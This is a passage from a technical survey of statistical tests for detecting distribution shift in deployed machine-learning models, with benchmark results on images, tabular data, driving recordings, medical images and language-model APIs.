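1. Train a new classifier to predict the training labels correctly and to disagree with f on the query batch. Each query input has weight 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than one training input.
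2. Set aside the query inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Stop after at most five classifiers.
3. Record φ, the share of the query batch on which at least one of them disagrees with f.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with m held-out reference inputs in place of the query batch.
5. Raise an alarm if φ exceeds the 95th percentile of the reference values.

A second version replaces φ with the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions, which is high when they are uncertain or contradict each other.

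The table gives the percentage of 100 query batches that each version detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column shows the best result among seven other methods at each batch size. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from several hospitals.

| Data | Batch size | Disagreement | Entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37 | 35 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83 | 92 | 74 |
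| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97 | 97 | 42 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96 | 100 | 89 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24 | 45 | 15 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82 | 100 | 98 |

The standard errors are up to five points, so Detectron's lead on ten CIFAR-10.1 photographs could be due to chance, but its lead on ten tissue images is much too large for that. Detectron does better partly because it trains and tests on the same query inputs, whereas a classifier two-sample test has to split them.

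Reusing the query inputs doesn't invalidate the test, because the reference batches go through the same procedure. If every calibration round used fresh reference inputs, the ranking argument for permutation tests would apply and the false-alarm guarantee would hold for every P, apart from a small correction for the finite number of rounds. The published algorithm draws every round's batch from one held-out pool, so batches can overlap and the guarantee is approximate. With batches of 50, avoiding overlap would take 5,000 held-out inputs.

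Detectron has no guarantee comparable to the soundness of TDS learning. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that if a classifier is sufficiently likely to disagree with f more often on unseen query inputs than on unseen reference inputs, then P ≠ Q. This theorem requires query inputs that the classifier didn't train on, so it doesn't cover the test they recommend. It also shows only that a shift exists, not that the shift is harmful.

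The evidence that Detectron responds to harmful shifts is experimental. On CIFAR-10.1, f was more accurate on the photographs left after each round of disagreement, so the classifiers tended to disagree with f where it was wrong. But accuracy fell in all three benchmark shifts, so the detection rates don't show how often Detectron would raise an alarm over a harmless shift.

It can also miss harmful shifts. A large network trained for too long learns to disagree with f everywhere, so φ is 1 on both the reference data and the new data. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when disagreement on the reference data reaches about 50%. A model class that is too simple causes too little disagreement. In the stadium example, every threshold classifier that fits the training data agrees with f, even though f is always wrong.

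### Tests for adverse shift

D-SOS (dataset shift with outlier scores), from *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022), replaces the null hypothesis that the two samples have the same distribution with the null that the query sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. The user chooses an outlier score for which higher values are worse, such as the model's uncertainty about its prediction. The test compares the share of each sample that scores above each of many thresholds, giving more weight to high thresholds. If the new photographs are all easier than the old ones, an ordinary two-sample test would eventually reject, but D-SOS would not.

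The statistic is a weighted version of the AUC, and shuffling the scores between the samples gives a threshold with the usual false-alarm guarantee when P = Q. *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the manual for the D-SOS software, warns that the reference scores must again come from validation data.

According to samesame's *Noninferiority Test (D-SOS)*, the documentation for another implementation, the user doesn't have to set a margin for how much worse is acceptable. This is convenient, but without a margin, a trivial increase in high scores can trigger an alarm if the sample is large enough.

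D-SOS also gives no bound on the model's error, so its usefulness depends on whether the outlier score is higher where the model makes mistakes. A score that measures distance from the reference data can be high for unusual photographs that are easy to classify, and low where two classes overlap in the densest part of the data. If the query sample comes mostly from that overlap, its outlier scores fall while the model's error rises.

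## What the tests detect on real data and deployed models

Only experiments can show how many photographs a test needs to detect image noise or a missing class. Many of these experiments reuse the design of the image benchmark *Failing Loudly*.

### A benchmark of simulated shifts

Rabanser and colleagues compared combinations of image representation and statistical test to find which detects a shift from the fewest images. They trained networks on 50,000 MNIST digits or 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and used 10,000 validation images as reference data. They then altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and zooming, making adversarial changes, or removing images of one class. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images. They ran each test at α = 0.05 on five random splits of the data, with 10 to 10,000 query images.

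The representations were the raw pixels, several reductions to 32 numbers (including one by an autoencoder with random, untrained weights), and the outputs of a network trained to classify the images. For most representations, Rabanser and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each number, with the Bonferroni correction, and a single MMD test with the median width. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected.

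| Representation | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS on each number | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| 32 principal components | KS on each number | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS on each number | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Class probabilities | KS on each number | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
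| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |

The class probabilities did best with KS tests but worst with MMD at 1,000 images. A likely reason is that a confident network gives most images probabilities very close to 0 or 1. If noise lowers a typical top probability from 0.9999 to 0.999, the distances between images barely change, so MMD barely changes. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, which changes a lot.

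The kind of shift matters more than the choice of test. The next table breaks down the results for KS tests on class probabilities, with each figure based on 30 tests.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong noise | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Adversarial changes | 43 | 83 | 90 |
| Some or all images of one class removed | 7 | 40 | 70 |
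| Only one class left, some images also transformed | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some of the misses are unavoidable. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share from 10% to about 9.1%. With 10,000 images per sample, that drop is about two standard errors, which usually isn't enough to pass a threshold corrected for ten tests.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of the benchmark's tests and came within 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points of the published detection rates on average. It also reported results separately for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the benchmark's averages combine. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined change to the images and class proportions on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. The two KS tests detected none of the adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, and MMD detected 7%. The replication didn't include the test on class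 probabilities, so it doesn't confirm the benchmark's main finding.

### Testing a classifier's outputs

Lipton and colleagues called their approach black-box shift detection because it needs only the predictions of an existing classifier. Their argument covers label shift, where the proportions of predicted classes change if and only if the true proportions do. Rabanser and colleagues found that the approach also detects noise, rotations and other shifts for which the argument doesn't hold. It takes very little extra computation, since the deployed classifier already computes the class probabilities.

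The classifier maps many different photographs to the same output, so some shifts in the photographs don't show up in its outputs. Many of these shifts are harmless, such as a darkening that leaves every prediction unchanged.

Harmful shifts can also leave the distribution of the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose cats and dogs each make up 10% of the photographs, and a new lens makes the network mistake 20% of the cats for dogs and 20% of the dogs for cats. If it gives these cats the probabilities it usually gives dogs, and these dogs the probabilities it usually gives cats, the distribution of its outputs stays the same, but it misclassifies another 4% of all photographs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but suspect that they are very rare unless an adversary creates them.

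Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the outputs further. They use a selective classifier, which abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, and measure its coverage, the share of inputs it classifies. They use a sample of reference data to calculate bounds that the coverage is unlikely to violate while the distribution stays the same, and raise an alarm when the coverage on a window of new inputs falls outside them.

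For example, suppose a very large reference sample shows that 90% of photographs exceed some confidence threshold. In a window of 100 photographs, the number below the threshold has a binomial distribution with mean 10. This number reaches 16 or more by chance about 4% of the time, so raising an alarm at 16 or more is a test at the 5% level. The published method uses a fixed number of thresholds and allows for the error in estimating coverage from a finite sample.

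Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with three pretrained networks and shifts ranging from simple noise to adversarial examples. They report that it matched or beat the best earlier methods, including KS tests on class probabilities, and reduced computing time by five orders of magnitude. Much of the speedup comes from not reprocessing the reference sample for each window. Sorting the reference values in advance would give KS tests part of the same speedup.

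A coverage test depends only on the network's confidence, so it misses any shift that leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged. If ships replace cats and the network is equally confident about both, a test on predicted classes would detect the change but a coverage test would not.

### Windows of images and single images

An operator can score each image separately or a whole window at once. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared the two approaches for drones, which have little computing power and may need an answer quickly. They trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs, and applied them to two other collections, AID and UCMerced, using only the classes the collections share. They then ran detection methods from three open-source libraries on the networks' internal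 features and outputs.

The single-image methods separated the two sources poorly. With a small network and UCMerced as the new data, six methods had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold that classified 95% of the images from one source correctly, every method misclassified 83% to 88% of the images from the other. Most took less than a millisecond per image.

The window-level tests compared 16, 32 or 64 new images with reference data, and most improved with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test, which is like the KS test but sums the squared gaps between the two cumulative distribution curves, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance missed the shift in most small windows. These detection rates need to be read alongside false-alarm rates, because they come only from shifted windows, where a detector that always raised an alarm would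 score 100%.

Shift is easier to detect in a window of images than in a single image, even with the same underlying score. If the score is normally distributed with the same spread for shifted and unshifted images, an AUC of 0.77 means that the two averages are about 1.05 standard deviations apart. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the score detects about 28% of single shifted images. The average over 16 independent images has a quarter of the spread, so it detects more than 99% of shifted windows at the same false-alarm rate.

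Bar-Shalom and colleagues scored every image in a window with two confidence measures that require little computation, then compared the average scores with a t-test. They found that this can miss shifts in the population. If a shift makes the network more confident about half the images and less confident about the other half, the average may not change.

The operator also has to wait for a window to fill. Almansour and Tonguz leave this wait out of their measurements because it depends on the camera. At one photograph per second, a window of 64 takes about a minute to fill, and that wait will usually matter far more than the computing time.

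### One column at a time or all columns together

Companies often monitor tables of data by testing each column separately. Pullu and colleagues compared this practice with testing all the columns jointly, first on 20 artificial data streams in which the inputs keep the same distribution but the rule for labelling them changes. They gave every test the labels as well as the inputs, since tests on the inputs alone could not have detected the change.

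MMD and tests based on random projections detected the change in all five families of streams, while KS tests on each column missed it completely in two. In those two families, the change was presumably in how the labels depend on the inputs, which column-by-column tests cannot detect.

The larger experiment used a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system. Of its 158 ordinary numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros, so Pullu and colleagues tested the other ten and added a label of their own. At first, the label recorded whether two groups of products looked similar. From 60% of the way through the table, it moved towards recording whether their descriptions were similar. The researchers divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each bucket with one fixed reference sample.

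KS tests on each column raised an alarm in every bucket, before and after the change. Two columns contained identification numbers, and the reference sample consisted of the first 10,000 rows of a separate table. The KS gap in those columns was about 0.20 throughout, compared with 0.06 in the label column after the change. The threshold for these sample sizes is about 0.02. The alarms were correct that the samples differed, but the difference came from how the rows had been selected. The obvious fix would be to choose the reference rows at random from data known to be normal, or to drop the identification numbers, but Pullu and colleagues have not yet tested either.

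MMD with random Fourier features gave the best results. When the label changed strongly, it flagged 80.4% of the changed buckets and 3.2% of the unchanged ones, taking about 2.7 seconds per bucket. An ordinary MMD test on subsamples of 3,000 rows took 36 seconds and flagged almost every bucket.

The 3.2% is less informative than it looks because it corresponds to a single unchanged bucket in each scenario, and the statistic spiked in the same bucket every time. That bucket contained a real shift that the experiment had not created. Its product groups were 19% larger on average than in the reference data, and their similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower.

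That bucket also largely determined the threshold of 0.003, because Pullu and colleagues based it on the 99th percentile of 29 unchanged buckets, without shuffling. If the features have the usual scaling, sampling error alone would give an average of only about 0.00001 with samples of this size. The published averages imply a mean of about 0.00006 for the other 28 buckets, several times the sampling error, so an exact test would probably have rejected P = Q for most of the buckets before anything was injected.

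The same test detected nothing when the label changed weakly. The new rule influenced the label 18 times less than in the strong version, and MMD is proportional to this influence, so the squared statistic fell by a factor of 324. The change was then probably smaller than the ordinary differences between buckets, so a lower threshold would not have helped much.

### Road tests in which every week is different

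Developers of self-driving cars compare software versions by driving them on public roads, where traffic is never the same twice. Lu and colleagues examined about 177,000 recordings of another vehicle cutting in, each 10 to 15 seconds long. They used a neural network to reduce each recording to 64 numbers, then trained a classifier to tell two sets of recordings apart. The driving software was the same in both sets, so the comparison measured differences in what the cars encountered.

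Recordings from different weeks in the same region were hard to tell apart, with a held-out accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 66.5% for recordings from different regions in the same week. With 4,000 held-out recordings, as in some of the checks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a certified total variation distance of at least 0.03 between weeks and 0.29 between regions. Accuracy was higher between regions than between weeks with all six kinds of classifier.

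Clips from the same drive share a road, weather and traffic, so they may not be as independent as the certificate requires. If clips from one drive appear in both the training and held-out parts, a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising the drive. Assigning each drive entirely to one part would prevent this.

The size of the representation hardly affected detection of the overall shift. With 10, 64 or 128 numbers per recording, accuracy in one comparison stayed between about 54% and 56%. But the size did affect where the shift appeared to be. The 10-number version found regions that barely overlapped with those from the 64-number version, and the 128-number version found no regions. Lu and colleagues conclude that 64 numbers work best, but they measured agreement with the 64-number version, so their measure necessarily favours that version.

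They use the regions to correct comparisons of driving comfort. If one type of situation made up 2% of the recordings in the first week and 4% in the second, each first-week recording of that type counts double. This weighting predicts how often uncomfortable driving would have occurred in the second week's traffic. For two later periods, the corrected rates were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the measured ones. The correction requires the rate of discomfort within each type of situation to stay the same, which fails if the representation leaves out something that affects comfort, such as a wet road.

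### Medical images

Hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis long after a model makes its prediction, or never, so tests that work on unlabelled images are attractive. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring should use tests with explicit error rates instead of occasional manual checks. They want separate tests for a change in the data and for a fall in the model's performance.

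Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated the monitoring of a deployed medical model in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease, using a collection of 130,486 retinal images, and then changed the mix of patients or the image quality. They compared a classifier two-sample test, a deep kernel test and KS tests on a network's outputs.

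The classifier test did best overall. With 1,000 images, it detected every shift in image quality and in the presence of other diseases. It was the only method to detect a change in the proportion of men and women, but it needed more than 30,000 images. All three methods detected images from outside the intended use with 300 images or fewer.

A change in the mix of patients can harm performance even if the model itself does not change. In this study, the network's sensitivity (the share of patients needing referral that it identified) ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. If a group with a sensitivity of 0.50 grew from 10% to 50% of the patients needing referral, and the rest had a sensitivity of 0.79, overall sensitivity would fall from 0.76 to about 0.65.

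### Texts from a language model

A company that uses a language model through another firm's interface (an API) can't see whether the provider has changed the model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits to save money or by training it further. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The test compares a sample of answers from the API with a sample of answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model.

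A permutation test suits this setting unusually well because the user can draw as many independent answers as the budget allows and shuffle them within each prompt.

Gao and colleagues use MMD with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations to a model. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the published models.

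This kernel is not characteristic, because the MMD depends only on the probabilities of each symbol at each position. A change to a real model is unlikely to leave all of these probabilities the same, so the weakness probably matters little.

Choosing the right prompts can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to detect a change in a model. Suppose the two most likely next words after a prompt are exactly tied, and a small change to the model raises the score of one of them by 0.05. Sampling temperature controls how random the answers are. At the usual temperature of 1, that word's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and detecting this reliably takes about 35,000 answers from each version of the model. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 99.3%, and about a dozen answers from each are enough. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) bases its test on such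 prompts, which it calls border inputs.

Nearest-neighbour tests are one way to detect drift in the texts that users send to a model. The operator converts each text to a list of numbers with a pretrained network, pools the old and new texts, and finds the nearest few neighbours of each. The statistic is the share of neighbours that come from the same sample as the text, which is about half if P = Q and the samples are of equal size. Shuffling the sample labels doesn't change the neighbours, so a permutation test takes little compute.

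A nearest-neighbour test works best when many texts change. Suppose five of 100 new texts concern a new topic, and the operator looks at four neighbours of each text. Each of the five will have the other four as its neighbours, but this raises the overall share of neighbours from the same sample by little more than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Several messages from one conversation can trigger a false alarm, as can near-identical frames of one scene.

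### When exact equality is the wrong hypothesis

The Trendyol buckets and the weeks of driving differed before anyone changed anything, so an operator would learn little from rejecting P = Q. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers usually treat as random samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A KS test on their pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10^(−10), but the difference didn't harm the classifier.

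The problem is worse for language models, because the most sensitive tests react to the smallest changes. Moving a model to different hardware can alter its calculations in the last decimal places. On a prompt where two words are tied as the most likely next word, that could change the answer, even if the model is just as useful as before.

One remedy is to test only the property that matters. An operator worried about offensive language can score every answer for toxicity and test the null hypothesis that both samples' scores have the same distribution. A change of wording that doesn't affect the distribution of scores then causes a false alarm with probability at most α.

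Another approach is to allow a margin, so that the null hypothesis becomes "P and Q are at most τ apart". Shuffling no longer gives a valid threshold, because the pooled data are not exchangeable when P and Q differ slightly. A betting test is easy to adapt. Suppose ordinary weeks of driving differ by a total variation distance of up to 0.06. Then no classifier can guess the week of a recording correctly more than 53% of the time. If a correct guess wins 1 and a wrong guess loses 1, the average payoff is at most 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from every payoff gives a bet that can't be profitable on average under this wider null hypothesis, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

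The margin slows detection, especially for shifts just outside it. The table gives the approximate number of recordings needed for the bettor's wealth to reach 20 with the best stake in each case.

| True accuracy of the classifier | Null hypothesis P = Q | Null hypothesis with a margin of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 149 | 302 |
| 54% | 940 | 15,000 |

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) combine both remedies in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They score answers from a baseline model and the model under test on a behaviour, and the user sets how large a difference to tolerate. In experiments on toxicity and translation quality, the test detected meaningful changes from hundreds of examples.

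Choosing τ is difficult, but past data can help. Pullu and colleagues in effect used past data this way when they set their threshold from unchanged buckets. An operator could also rank a new bucket among past ones, as with whole hospitals, but with 29 past buckets the smallest possible p-value is 1/30.

A fixed threshold does not reliably control false alarms unless it is calibrated. Pullu and colleagues also tried a sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the distance between the samples over random directions, with a fixed threshold of 0.05. On unshifted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, it raised false alarms 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the sample size. On the Trendyol table, the same threshold gave a false alarm rate of about 10%.

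### Whether an alarm meant lower accuracy

The number of examples needed for detection varied far more between shifts than between tests. It ranged from ten or twenty images when only one class was left to more than 30,000 for a change in the proportion of men and women. This number did not indicate how harmful a shift was, as the following cases with a labelled outcome show.

| Data | Was the shift detected? | Effect on the model |
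|---|---|---|
| MNIST, official training and test sets | Yes | Judged harmless |
| COIL-100, objects seen from the other side | Yes | No harm to accuracy |
| MNIST, moderate rotation, movement and zoom | Yes | Accuracy fell further as more images were affected |
| Aerial photographs from another collection | Yes, by most tests with large enough windows | Accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points |

How much accuracy falls also depends on the model. On the aerial photographs in UCMerced, it fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18, a small network, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for ViT-B/16, a larger one.

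An operator can't use these studies to estimate how likely it is that an alarm means lower accuracy. That probability depends on how often harmful and harmless shifts occur in practice, but the experimenters chose which shifts to include. The Trendyol experiment can't be used for this either, because its label was artificial and no model was predicting it.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling a few images after an alarm. They train a classifier to tell query images from reference images, label those it most confidently assigns to the query sample, and check the deployed model's predictions against the labels. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless shifts and needed only a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as there were images. But the most unusual images are not representative of the batch. If a shift affects 10% of the batch, the model may fail on nearly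 all the selected images and still be right about most of the batch.

Labelling a random selection measures overall accuracy directly. Suppose a model was 95% accurate, and the operator labels 200 random photographs from the new batch. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more errors has a false-alarm rate below 5% and detects a fall in accuracy to 88% about 97% of the time. Labelling a random selection also works for concept shift.
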